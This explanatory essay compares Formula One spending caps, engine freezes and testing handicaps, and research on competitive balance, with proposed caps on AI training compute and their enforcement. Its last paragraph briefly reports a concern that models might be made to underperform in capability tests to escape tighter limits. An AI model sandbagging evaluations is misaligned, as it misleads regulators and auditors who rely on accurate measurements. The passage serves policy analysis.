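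Cadillac had the least to build on. Formula One confirmed its entry only in March 2025, a year before its first race, although the team had started work earlier, hoping for approval. It bought engines and gearboxes from Ferrari and hired two race-winning drivers, Sergio Pérez and Valtteri Bottas. Its first team principal, Graeme Lowdon, had helped run Virgin, one of the teams that entered in 2010 expecting a spending cap that was never introduced during its time in the sport. Cadillac did have a cap, as well as the largest testing allowance, but scored no points in 23 races. Only the top ten finishers score points, so a zero doesn't show how far behind a team was. But Haas, which bought much more from Ferrari, scored 29 points in its first season in 2016, when its rivals had no spending cap. One season of equal spending limits was evidently not enough to make a new team competitive.

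### Why an established team led

Tombazis told The Race that equal spending doesn't produce equal cars because "you accumulate an advantage of knowledge through many years", and under a cap a team that is behind can't catch up by spending more. He compared it to a marathon that one runner wins by 20 minutes. The winner starts the next marathon 20 minutes ahead, so if both run as they did before, the gap grows to 40 minutes. On this view, weaker teams need extra testing or upgrades, as well as an equal budget, to make up for the head start.

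The comparison fits buildings, simulators and test benches, which a team keeps from one year to the next. Mercedes had made hybrid engines since 2014 and spent heavily on them before any cap applied. Hunt repeats a rumour that it spent a billion dollars on its first. If that is even roughly true, a newcomer limited to $130 million a year would need almost eight years to spend as much. Much of Mercedes' equipment and many of its methods would still have been useful for the 2026 engine, even though the design was new.

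However, the field closed up between 2021 and 2025, whereas the marathon comparison, taken literally, implies that gaps grow every year. Rivals copy what they can see and hire each other's staff, while the leader runs out of easy improvements. New rules also cancel part of the head start. McLaren, the reigning champion, began 2026 well behind Mercedes, although both teams used Mercedes engines.

One possible reason Mercedes came out ahead of McLaren is that it designed its engine and car together. A maker must supply its customers with the same hardware and software, but its own team can influence the engine's design from the beginning. McLaren, a customer, had stronger results late in the year, as one would expect if it needed time to understand the engine. Mercedes also had more aerodynamic testing. Teams could begin that work on the 2026 cars in January 2025, and in the first half of that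 year Mercedes, which had finished fourth in 2024, was allowed 85% of the baseline (272 wind-tunnel runs per period), while McLaren was allowed 70% (224 runs). The handicap may have helped to replace one leader with another, as it perhaps had in 2022, but the team that benefited was already one of the richest. Sauber was allowed 368 runs per period and finished eighth as Audi.

Earlier spending explains why the same four teams stayed in front better than it explains which of them won. Ferrari has been making Formula One cars and engines for longer than anyone and was free to invest before the caps, yet it finished 191 points behind. Aston Martin invested later, and its 2026 results showed no benefit from its new buildings.

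## What statistical studies of competitive balance find

Economists and statisticians have tried to sum up each Formula One season in a single number, to compare seasons decades apart and test whether rule changes make the sport more even. Their conclusions depend heavily on what they count. Budzinski and Feddersen (2019), in *Measuring competitive balance in Formula One Racing*, pointed out pitfalls in the choice of data and method.

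### How the measures work

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration. Economists developed it for market shares, but it works equally well for shares of wins or points:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is one team's share. The index is 1 if one team takes everything and 0.1 if ten teams share equally. In 2023 Red Bull won 21 races and Ferrari one, so the HHI of wins was (21/22)² + (1/22)² = 0.91. In 2024 four teams won 9, 6, 5 and 4 races, and the index fell to 0.27. The HHI of points hardly moved, from 0.208 to 0.206. Red Bull's share of the points fell from 35% to 22%, but McLaren, Ferrari and Mercedes took more, partly from the smaller teams. A researcher who counted wins would report a transformed championship, and one who counted points would report almost no change.

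Rank correlation compares the order of the teams in two seasons. The usual version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the number of places a team moved and n is the number of teams. It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. Ten teams raced in both 2025 and 2026. Williams and Alpine moved four places, McLaren and Aston Martin three, Ferrari two, four other teams one, and Red Bull none. The squares add up to 58, so ρ = 1 − 348/990 = 0.65.

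The Kemény distance is the number of pairs that swap order between two rankings. The top four in 2025 were McLaren, Mercedes, Red Bull and Ferrari, and in 2026 they were Mercedes, Ferrari, Red Bull and McLaren. McLaren fell behind the other three and Ferrari passed Red Bull, so four of the six pairs swapped, which gives a normalised distance of 0.67. Petróczy and Csató also use a version that gives more weight to changes near the top by counting a swap between positions k and k + 1 as 1/k. Turning the 2025 order into the 2026 order takes one swap between first and second, one between second and third, and two between third and fourth. The weighted distance is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 2/3 = 2.17 out of a possible 3, or 0.72 when normalised.

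The HHI comes closest to capturing spread, but it measures the spread of results rather than lap times, and it stays the same if two teams exchange totals. Rank correlation and Kemény distance capture order but ignore how close the teams were. None of the three captures the entry of a new team well. Rank measures usually leave out a team that is missing from one of the rankings, and Cadillac's zero points in 2026 added nothing to the HHI. Some researchers rescale the HHI so that an equal split gives zero. Counting Cadillac raises the rescaled 2026 figure from 0.118 to 0.127, which makes the championship look slightly less balanced.

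### Trends over decades

Petróczy and Csató calculated the distance between the drivers' starting order and finishing order for each race from 1950 to 2024, then averaged the results by season. On this measure, balance has been worse in the last two decades than ever before, whichever weights they used. Ranking drivers instead of teams probably makes little difference, because only ten of the 190 pairs among twenty drivers are teammates, and van Kesteren and Bergkamp attributed most of the variation in results to the constructor.

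The distance between start and finish measures how much a race changed the order on the grid, not whether leaders keep their lead over the years. If twenty identical cars lined up by lottery and could not overtake, the distance would be zero, the worst possible score, even though any driver might become champion. Petróczy and Csató therefore also compared the finishing orders of every pair of races within a season, which comes closer to measuring whether the same people keep winning. By that measure, too, balance has not improved in recent decades. Starting orders used to vary less from race to race than finishing orders, but the two now vary about equally.

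The most useful figures on how the order changes between seasons come from Frasch's undergraduate honours thesis, *Competitive Balance in Formula 1 Racing* (2024), which covers 1998 to 2023. Frasch correlated each team's points with its points in the previous year, and most of the correlations were between 0.6 and 1. The correlation turned negative in 2009, when new aerodynamic rules took effect, and dipped in 2014, when the hybrid engines arrived. The order therefore changed most when the FIA made teams redesign important parts of their cars.

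Frasch also found that two common measures moved in opposite directions. The HHI of wins rose over the period, which suggests less balance, while the Gini coefficient of points fell, which suggests more. The Gini is 0 when everyone scores the same and approaches 1 when one competitor scores all the points. Both measures can be right, as the 2023 and 2024 seasons illustrate, but the points system had also changed. Until 2002 only the first six finishers scored, and the winner took 10 of the 26 points available, or 38%. From 2003 eight drivers scored and the winner's share was 26%. Since 2010 ten have scored and it has been about 25%. The same finishing orders would therefore produce a more equal points table now than in 1998, which explains part of the fall in the Gini.

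How a study treats teams that score nothing can matter just as much. Pedroche (2025), in *Competitiveness of Formula 1 championship from 2012 to 2022*, measured how much the order changed from race to race, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (a complete reversal every time). When he tied scoreless teams for last place, the constructors' figure was 0.246 in both 2012 and 2022. Its lowest value was 0.162, in 2014, when Mercedes had its largest engine advantage. When he left scoreless teams out, the figure fell from 0.405 in 2012 to 0.238 in 2022. Three teams scored no points in 2012, and tying them for last in every race adds many pairs of teams that never change order. Pedroche found no statistically significant difference between the two methods' averages over the whole period, but they give different answers about whether the order changed less in 2022 than in 2012.

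### Why the studies disagree about dates

Petróczy and Csató looked for lasting changes with the Bai–Perron test, which divides a series into segments, fits a straight line to each, and chooses the dividing years that leave the smallest errors. It placed breaks in the start-to-finish measure at 1965, 1981 and 1992. The 1965 season was the last before the sport raised the engine limit from 1.5 to 3 litres. In 1981 new rules restricted the sliding skirts that sealed air under the cars, and the first Concorde Agreement reorganised the sport's finances. For the 1992 break, Petróczy and Csató point to a steady fall in technical failures, as the sport had no comparable overhaul around that time.

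In *Competitiveness in Formula One*, Peeters and Wesselbaum (2023) studied only 1993 to 2019, using a measure that accounts for competitors belonging to teams. They found that competitiveness declined from the mid-2000s to the early 2010s and associated the decline with rule changes such as engine restrictions. According to Petróczy and Csató, Peeters and Wesselbaum identified turning points in 2005, 2011 and 2019 by looking at the graph.

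Much of the disagreement comes from the methods. By default, the Bai–Perron test requires every segment to contain at least 15% of the data, or 11 of the 75 seasons, so it could not have found breaks in both 2005 and 2011, which are only six seasons apart. It also compared the 2000s with much larger swings in earlier decades, which Peeters and Wesselbaum did not include. But when Petróczy and Csató reduced the minimum to 5%, or three seasons, they still found no break after 1991. This is evidence against a lasting change in the 2000s, though not against a temporary one. The supposed turning point in 2019 is especially doubtful because it was the last season in the data.

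The two studies agree more closely on starting orders. Petróczy and Csató confirm that starting orders became more competitive between 1993 and 2005 and again between 2011 and 2019, and they find a break in 2009 using their own test.

The decline that Peeters and Wesselbaum found only partly overlaps with the V8 freeze. It began about two years before the freeze and ended around 2011, while the engines were still frozen. In 2011, Formula One also introduced the drag reduction system, a movable rear-wing flap that helps a driver overtake. Other engine restrictions may have contributed to the decline, but the dates don't support blaming the freeze for most of it.

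### Do rule changes improve balance?

Mastromarco and Runkel (2004), in *Rule Changes and Competitive Balance in Formula One Motor Racing*, start with a model of why the FIA changes the rules so often. Two teams compete for prize money, and the abler one gets more performance for the same spending. A new rule makes performance more expensive for both. In the simplest version, if a unit of performance costs the abler team 1 and its rival 2, the abler team takes 2/3 of the points. If a rule adds 1 to both costs, the abler team's share falls to 3/5. The rule slows the cars but makes the contest closer, which benefits the FIA if viewers care enough about close racing.

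In this model, both teams choose to spend the same amount, so a common spending cap would reduce their spending equally and leave their shares of the points unchanged. Real teams, however, had very different budgets before 2021. In *Race to the Podium*, Rockerbie and Easton (2021) used financial data for 2012 to 2019 and found that larger budgets improved results, but at a diminishing rate. This suggests that a cap would help poorer teams somewhat, though by less than the difference in budgets implies.

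Mastromarco and Runkel tested their model on the 1950 to 2003 seasons, using the standard deviation of the teams' points to measure imbalance. Each extra point of standard deviation was followed by 2.8% more rule changes the next year. After 1970, each additional serious or fatal accident was associated with about 22% more rule changes. The standard deviation of points was about 5.2% lower in seasons with 10% more non-safety rule changes, and 2.6% lower in seasons with 10% more safety rule changes.

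The evidence that rule changes improve balance is weaker than Mastromarco and Runkel's wording suggests. They describe the effects as significant at the 5% and 10% levels, but the p-values, 0.058 and 0.112, narrowly miss those thresholds. The paper also lists 131 observations for a period of 54 seasons. This looks like a misprint, because the confidence intervals are as wide as one would expect from about a dozen observations. The regression uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so it can include only seasons with both safety and non-safety changes. It also gives a change to cockpit dimensions the same weight as a change to engine size. According to Petróczy and Csató, the published version of 2009 extended the data to 2005 and reached the same conclusions.

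Judde, Booth and Brooks (2013) examined the seasons from 1950 to 2010 and, as Frasch reports, found that rule changes delayed the title decision by 6.9%. If that means 6.9% of the season, the delay is between one and two races in a 20-race year. They found no meaningful effect on the number of lead changes within races, and Petróczy and Csató add that the effect on long-term dominance was limited. The same driver may still win a title race that lasts one race longer, even though the longer contest is better entertainment.

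Regression to the mean complicates any comparison of seasons before and after a rule change. An extreme season is usually due partly to luck, so the next one tends to be less extreme whatever the FIA does. Suppose a champion wins 55% of the races in an average season, and half of any departure from that average carries over to the following year. After a season in which the champion won 95%, the expected figure for the next year would be 75%, even without a rule change. If the FIA tends to change the rules after lopsided seasons, the new rules will seem to have worked even when they had no effect.

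Red Bull won 95% of Formula One races in 2023. The FIA left the main technical rules alone for 2024, and no team won more than 38% of the races that year. If the FIA had rewritten the rules between the two seasons, many people would have credited the new rules with the closest championship in years.

Mastromarco and Runkel's regression is less exposed to this problem because it compares levels of imbalance across seasons rather than changes from one season to the next. But it leaves out the previous season's imbalance, so it may instead understate the benefit of rule changes. Dominance tends to last, and the FIA changes more rules when a team is dominant, so seasons with many changes would start out less balanced than others. A better test would compare lopsided seasons that led to major rule changes with equally lopsided ones that did not, but there are few of either.

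Mastromarco and Runkel also expected the benefit to fade within a season or two, as more capable teams learned the new rules faster. This would give the FIA a reason to change the rules again. The 2025 season gives this some support, since McLaren moved well ahead under stable rules, although the gaps across the field as a whole had narrowed.

### Studies of the years around the spending cap

Lap times give the most direct evidence on spread. *The Impact of FIA's 2022 Rule Changes on Competitive Balance*, an undergraduate honours thesis (Prince, 2023), compared race laps from 2021 and 2022, adjusting for driver, track and lap. The standard deviation of lap times fell by 8.8% and the Gini coefficient by 6.8%. The slowest 5% of lap times became faster and the rest became slower. The share of total time taken by the fastest fifth of laps did not measurably change, so Prince concluded that the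 closer racing was among drivers outside the fastest group. Petróczy and Csató report that a journal article on the same two seasons (Lee, Prince and Zeager, 2026) also found a narrower range of lap times, with gains for the slowest drivers.

Both studies are about the redesigned cars of 2022. They provide little evidence about the spending cap, because it applied in both seasons at nearly the same level. The testing handicap also became steeper in 2022, so the redesign may not explain the whole effect.

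*The Impact of Financial Regulations on Competitive Balance* (Foghsgaard and Nymand, 2024), a master's thesis from Copenhagen Business School, is the study that addresses the budget cap most directly. It covers 1998 to 2023 and uses regressions, a normalised HHI and Spearman correlations to test balance within races, within seasons and between seasons. Foghsgaard and Nymand found the cap's effect ambiguous, with no evidence that it improved any of the three kinds of balance. They warned that the 2022 technical rules obscured the result. Their data also included only three seasons under the cap, too few to rule out a useful effect or one that takes longer to appear.

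Official results can extend the simpler measures beyond the years these studies cover. In the table, a lower figure means more balance or more movement. The 2026 rank correlation excludes Cadillac, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Season | HHI of wins | HHI of points | Rank correlation with previous season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.55 | 0.223 | 0.82 |
| 2020 | 0.61 | 0.193 | 0.83 |
| 2021 | 0.42 | 0.195 | 0.84 |
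| 2022 | 0.63 | 0.219 | 0.79 |
| 2023 | 0.91 | 0.208 | 0.79 |
| 2024 | 0.27 | 0.206 | 0.81 |
| 2025 | 0.46 | 0.190 | 0.70 |
| 2026 | – | 0.207 | 0.65 |

None of the columns shows a clear and lasting change when the cap began in 2021. The order became less stable in 2025 and 2026, which might be a delayed effect of the cap. But the technical rules changed completely in 2026, and most of the movement in 2025 was in the lower places. Teams outside the big four accounted for 42 of the 50 squared places in the 2025 calculation.

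The HHI of wins also varies far too much for a moderate effect to be detectable. It averaged 0.54 over the first five seasons of the cap, close to its values for 2019 and 2020. If those five seasons were independent draws from a stable distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true average would run from about 0.24, an unusually open championship, to 0.84, where one team wins nearly every race. The data are therefore compatible with a large improvement in competitive balance, a large deterioration or no effect.

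Petróczy and Csató's break test could not have settled the matter either. With a minimum of 11 seasons per segment, it could not detect a break after 2013. The 5% setting allowed a break in 2020, the last season before the cap, and the test found none. But this is weak evidence, because it relies on a trend line through only four seasons, 2021 to 2024.

### Why no study isolates the cap

Data from more seasons would only partly help separate the cap's effect, because the cap arrived at the same time as the testing handicap and a new split of prize money, and new cars followed a year later. No team raced without the cap, so there is no control group within the sport.

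A researcher could learn something by comparing the richest teams, whose spending the cap cut, with the poorest, whose spending it left alone. If the cap mattered, the gap between the two groups should have shrunk after 2021. But the handicap and the new prize money favoured the same poorer teams, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of all three. The cap would also affect the results of teams it did not restrict, because when one team gains a place another loses one. Lap times would be a better measure than positions, though they also change with new technical rules.

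Another racing series could serve as a control group if its competitive balance followed the same trend as Formula One's before 2021. Petróczy and Csató suggest applying their measures to IndyCar, MotoGP and NASCAR. This would at least show whether competition in those series became closer at the same time, although each has its own rule changes.

Cars break down less often than they used to, which complicates comparisons over longer periods. A breakdown in the leading car lets someone else win, so reliability makes results more predictable. If a car is fast enough to win every race it finishes, it will win 16 races out of 20 if it breaks down in four, and 19 if it breaks down in one. The HHI of wins would rise even though the car's speed advantage had not changed. Limits on the number of engines each driver can use in a season may have added to this effect, since they require engines that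 last.

It is less clear that reliability improves steadily while the rules stay the same. In *Does Mechanical Reliability Increase by the End of an F1 Regulatory Period?*, a short paper in a student-level journal, Davis (2026) compared mechanical retirements in the first and last years of seven sets of rules between 1994 and 2025. None of the differences was statistically significant, but each comparison included only six to nine teams, and the largest improvement, between 2017 and 2021, was close to significant (p = 0.067). Researchers comparing 2021 with 2017 could therefore mistake the effect of better reliability for an effect of the cap, which would make the cap look worse for balance than it was.

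## How a cap on AI training compute compares with the Formula One limits

A "frozen training budget" for AI could mean that governments limit the compute in each training run, limit the total that each developer uses in a year, or stop new training above a certain size. A limit on each run resembles Formula One's fuel-flow limit, a limit on the yearly total resembles the cost cap and the quota on simulation computing, and a halt resembles an engine freeze. These racing rules affected leaders differently, so the likely effect of a compute cap depends on its type.

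In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Over 1,000 people signed it, according to *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI's future. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) say that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Formula One's teams had a similar problem when they tried to limit spending through an agreement that any of them could leave.

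### A limit on each training run

The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, give an example of a per-run limit of 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model and 10²⁰ FLOP a second to run it. The United States would first ask companies to stop any larger training runs. It would then require them to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and later negotiate for an international agency to take over. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar "Compute Pause Button", which would block runs above a critical threshold through chip supply controls, licensing or the hardware itself.

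Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so Aguirre's limit on running a model allows about 100,000 H100s. At full speed, the same chips would take about 116 days to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP.

A cap on compute per training run, like the fuel-flow limit, restricts the product but not the research behind it. From 2014 every engine maker had the same maximum fuel flow, and Mercedes won by turning more of the fuel into power. Developers would similarly compete to get more capability from the same number of operations, and the developer with the most compute for experiments would have an advantage. The blogger felipecalerof puts final training runs at only about 10% of companies' research and development compute in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, although this figure comes mainly from an estimate for one company in one year.

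Suppose a leader has 10²⁸ FLOP a year for research and development, a rival has 2 × 10²⁷, and each makes one training run at the 10²⁷ limit. The leader has 9 × 10²⁷ left for experiments and the rival has 10²⁷, so the leader can do nine times as much experimental work even though their final runs are the same size.

If AI followed the Formula One pattern, the leader under a compute cap would probably stay ahead for several years, and the gap would then narrow as further efficiency became harder to find. Three of the four engine makers were within about 2% of one another by 2019. But this is only one episode, and the FIA was also rationing engine changes for its first three seasons, so it supports only a weak prediction.

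The starting positions also differ, because every engine maker could burn fuel at the maximum rate in its first race, while many AI developers cannot yet afford a training run at the limit. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A high per-run cap would stop the leaders' runs from growing while such companies raised the money to match them, and only after that would the contest be mainly about efficiency.

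### A limit on a developer's total compute

Under felipecalerof's proposal, each company would have a yearly cap on all the compute it uses for research and development, and would pay a progressive tax on its use below the cap. A separate limit on each run would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one huge model. He gives no figure for the yearly cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) considers a similar budget that resets at regular intervals, with 10²¹ FLOP per interval as an example, and an alternative that limits how much hardware a developer has.

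Formula One's computing quota works in much the same way as a cap on AI training compute. The sport's cost cap is broader because it also covers staff and parts, whereas a developer under a compute cap could still spend as much as it liked on researchers and data.

The AI Futures Project proposes shares instead of a fixed amount. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. The two approaches would treat laggards very differently. In this invented example, three developers have 100, 30 and 10 units of compute and would use all of it to develop new models if they could:

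| Rule | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | A's compute as a multiple of C's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Cap of 50 units | 50 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Cap of 20 units | 20 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Cap of 5 units | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5% of own compute | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

The last two rules slow the leader equally, but a cap of 5 units removes its advantage in compute, while the 5% rule preserves it. Formula One's cost cap is a fixed amount. If the FIA had instead told every team to halve its spending, Mercedes would still have outspent Haas by the same ratio. The published safety research would help laggards somewhat, because everyone could use any capability gains from it.

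The racing results suggest that a fixed cap on training compute would bring developers closer in capability but leave the same few in front. The evidence for a narrower gap is moderate at best, because other changes that favoured weaker teams arrived with the cost cap. The evidence that leaders stay in front is somewhat better, because the same four teams won nearly every race under the cap, including in 2026 under new technical rules. As in racing, the leaders would keep what they had built before the cap, which for AI developers includes models, data and methods.

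A cap on training compute could let developers trade their allowances, as in carbon markets, whereas the FIA does not let teams buy wind-tunnel runs from one another. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes giving companies free yearly allowances of power for running AI models and letting smaller companies sell what they do not need. The proposal does not cover training, because its authors think a blanket cap on development compute would be harsh and unrealistic. If a government applied trading to training, the leader could buy back much of what the cap had taken away. Laggards that sold allowances would gain money but give up some of their chance to catch up.

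### A halt to new training

The proposal closest to an engine freeze is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set these limits, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats:

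| Activity | Compute | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval, monitoring and approved techniques only |
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model made before the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The list of approved techniques works much like the homologation of engines. The treaty would also require any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could not easily train a banned model on the chips it could legally keep outside these facilities.

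A company that already owned a large model would have an advantage that competitors could not legally overcome by training their own. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from that year, used about 4 × 10²⁴. A newcomer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model with only a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1.

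The freeze gives the strongest racing evidence of the three, because Renault fell behind during both engine freezes and could not simply build a better engine in either. But the gaps grew partly because engine makers also used exceptions meant for reliability to gain power. The treaty's technical body could likewise make exceptions, allowing larger training runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. A company might use a medical project to develop skills that also help with general models, so regulators would need to watch these exceptions closely.

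A halt would not necessarily preserve companies' commercial ranking. The draft's restrictions on methods do not cover prompting, because prompting leaves the trained model unchanged. Companies could therefore compete on instructions, tools and products built around existing models, as Red Bull used aerodynamics to win titles with a weaker engine.

The treaty goes further than an engine freeze by also banning research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues argue that without this ban, the compute needed to reach a given capability would keep falling about threefold a year. Formula One has never stopped development of the whole car, so its record is a poor guide to what would happen if the research ban worked.

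Under the AI Futures Project's stopgap, a simpler halt, companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers. The group warns that companies might rush to generate training data before the halt and save it for later. Mercedes and Renault similarly hurried to finish new engines before the freezes of 2007 and 2022. A long notice period would therefore favour the developer with the most compute.

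### How leads spread and last in AI

An AI developer can keep its training method secret, so the method is more like the combustion inside an engine than a car's wing, which rivals can photograph. When Honda returned to Formula One in 2015, it could not see its rivals' combustion and took seven seasons to match it. If AI developers could copy only what they saw, they would probably catch up slowly, as engine makers did.

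Rivals can learn from an AI model by using it. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. Epoch AI considers this the most promising way for developers with little compute to keep up, although it probably can't make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Formula One teams cannot rent a rival's car and measure it every day. A cap on training compute alone would still let trailing developers use distillation, unless it also counted the compute used to train the stronger model toward their limit.

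*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, calls for participants to let each other see all AI research, according to *Total research transparency would be nice*. Formula One does nearly the opposite with aerodynamic testing, since FIA rules allow only the team that acquired data through restricted testing to have it. If everyone could read the leader's results, a lead in AI would depend mainly on compute and on how quickly people could apply what they read, so the racing record would probably overstate how long an AI lead would last.

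Engineers and AI researchers both take knowledge with them when they change employers. Red Bull built the best combustion engine of 2026 partly with people from Mercedes. AI researchers move both ways between rich and poor developers, but rich ones can pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. A compute cap might widen this difference, because a leader could raise salaries with the money it could no longer spend on training. Formula One limits this kind of shift by counting most engineers' pay towards its cost cap.

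The biggest difference in copying is that anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and enough chips can run the same model. McLaren had confidential Ferrari information in 2007, but a team with a rival's drawings still has to make the parts. If training were halted, a single theft could give a laggard the leader's best model, and a published model would be available to everyone. The prediction that a freeze preserves the leader's advantage therefore holds only while the leader keeps its weights secure.

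Other differences make AI leads more durable. Every Formula One team starts the season with zero points, whereas an AI company keeps its customers and the revenue from them while it develops the next model. It may also learn from their use of the product. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from training on customer data, partly because serving customers would otherwise help them get around a limit on development. Under a cap on total compute, a company could not use its revenue to buy more research computing, but it could still spend it on more staff or data.

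AI systems can also help develop their successors, which no car can do. Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap between rich and poor developers, because the leaders can run more copies of better models. A per-run cap would leave much of that work unrestricted, while felipecalerof's cap on all research compute would count it. The AI Futures Project suggests limiting it more directly by allowing companies to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A leader could then no longer use its newest model for research. A laggard would lose less if its best model was already nine months old, or if it could use an older one from the leader.

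Some of these differences would lengthen leads in AI and others would shorten them, and it is unclear which effect is larger. Leads should last longer than in Formula One if leading developers automate most of their research and keep the results private, but they should be much shorter if rivals can steal or distil the best models.

### Purpose and enforcement

The FIA limits teams partly to produce close racing. A government that capped training compute would want slower or safer progress and might see no harm, or even a benefit, in the same developer staying ahead, so it could not judge the cap by how often the leader changed. The FIA can also change the rules to give other teams a chance when a championship gets dull, but a sudden change in who controls the strongest AI would be dangerous.

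This difference in purpose matters most when a cap ends. Chips and methods keep improving during a slowdown, so developers can make a larger jump afterward. People who study slowdowns call this unused potential an overhang. felipecalerof recommends raising the cap gradually, partly to keep the overhang small. Formula One gives some reason to worry about who would benefit, because Mercedes gained its large engine advantage in 2014, straight after the V8 freeze ended. If a long halt ended all at once, the developers that had prepared best for its end might lead at first, regardless of who led during it.

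Formula One also has one regulator, the FIA, and all eleven teams accept its inspections as a condition of entry. Each team may use only one wind tunnel in a twelve-month period. Engine makers must photograph their test benches every ten minutes and keep the pictures for at least two years, according to the FIA. Even with powers like these, the FIA could not establish whether Ferrari's 2019 engine had always been legal.

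A purely American cap might come fairly close to this arrangement. It would cover a few large companies, and the AI Futures Project proposes placing auditors inside them with wide access to their systems. An international cap would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips, so their proposed treaty would put inspectors from both countries at each monitored training run.

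Finding hidden chips may be the weakest part of enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. That threshold is more than 600 times the size of the largest group of chips MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored. They also cite Epoch AI's attempt to trace the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, which left hundreds of thousands to millions without a known owner. New chips are easier to track because a handful of companies make them and the equipment they require.

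Weak enforcement would change who benefits. If only the companies that governments could inspect obeyed the cap, it would mainly benefit developers outside it. Formula One's limits have not faced this problem, because the regulator knows every team that competes.

### Counting compute

Developers will try to get more from each unit of compute, whatever unit a regulator counts. Formula One teams did this both before and after the FIA changed its unit of computing, by using chips that suited each definition. A regulator of AI training should expect the same and plan to revise its unit.

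The effect of a compute cap depends on seemingly minor definitions. AI chips can work with shorter, less precise numbers to save time and energy. MIRI's draft treaty counts either the total number of operations or the equivalent number on 16-bit numbers, whichever is higher, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as a full operation. If it counted as half, a developer could switch to 8-bit numbers and perform twice as many operations within the same limit. The draft also measures a cluster by both its memory and its speed, so a company could not stay under the limit by linking many slow chips with large memories.

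Regulators must also decide whether failed attempts count. Under Aguirre's accounting, discarded trial models do not count towards the total for the model a developer keeps. A developer could train twenty models at 10²⁷ FLOP each, use 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in all, and comply with the limit by keeping one. Engine makers had the same freedom to discard designs under the token system. felipecalerof would count failed runs, which would remove this advantage but require regulators to track many small experiments. Keep the Future Human is stricter about distillation, because it adds the larger model's training compute to the total for the model that learned from it.

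A company might also relabel its work. Machine learning on simulation results already falls outside Formula One's computing limit, and an AI developer could record research as customer service, as felipecalerof points out. He would keep the limit on individual runs partly because a large training run is harder to disguise.

A compute limit also needs revision as methods advance, just as the FIA has committed to revising its simulation limits periodically. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²² FLOP after four years to hold capability constant. MIRI's treaty currently allows anyone to train at 10²² FLOP without approval. At the same rate of progress, the thousandfold difference between Aguirre's limit and MIRI's is equivalent to about six years.

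Leaders may resist changes that threaten their lead. Mercedes blocked the proposal to let its rivals develop their engines during the 2015 season. Under MIRI's treaty, the United States and China would each have a veto over new thresholds. The head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries agreed to it. The two countries may refuse to join without a veto, but it would let the current leaders block changes to their own limits.

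### Whether laggards should get a handicap

Formula One gives lower-placed teams more aerodynamic testing and weaker engine makers more upgrades. An AI regulator could likewise give smaller developers a larger compute allowance. One reason to consider this is that a cap that seemed to lock in the current leaders might look like a cartel, and laggards would have less reason to accept it. Another is that a single dominant developer could gain too much power. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that Plan A would let many companies and countries catch up near the frontier, as part of a system in which no state could safely break away and build a superintelligence first.

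A stronger eleventh team is good for motor racing and harms nobody, but another developer with a dangerous AI system is another possible source of accidents, theft or misuse. For illustration, the AI Futures Project discusses three leading companies that each run a 1% risk of catastrophe a month. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 18 months would be about 42%, and with six such companies it would be about 66%. A handicap that helped three more companies reach the frontier could therefore do considerable harm, even if the new companies were as careful as the existing leaders.

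A fixed cap helps laggards even without an explicit handicap, because it restricts only the companies that would have used more compute. felipecalerof notes that this lets followers catch up, which makes some risks worse. Koopmanschap and Barten add that an agreement gets harder to enforce as more actors become able to break it. Giving laggards extra compute would add to both problems.

A handicap based on measured capability would also give developers a reason to look weak, as ADUO did for engine makers. The AI Futures Project expects that companies might make their models underperform in tests to avoid tighter limits, and a handicap would give them another reason to do so. The project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks.

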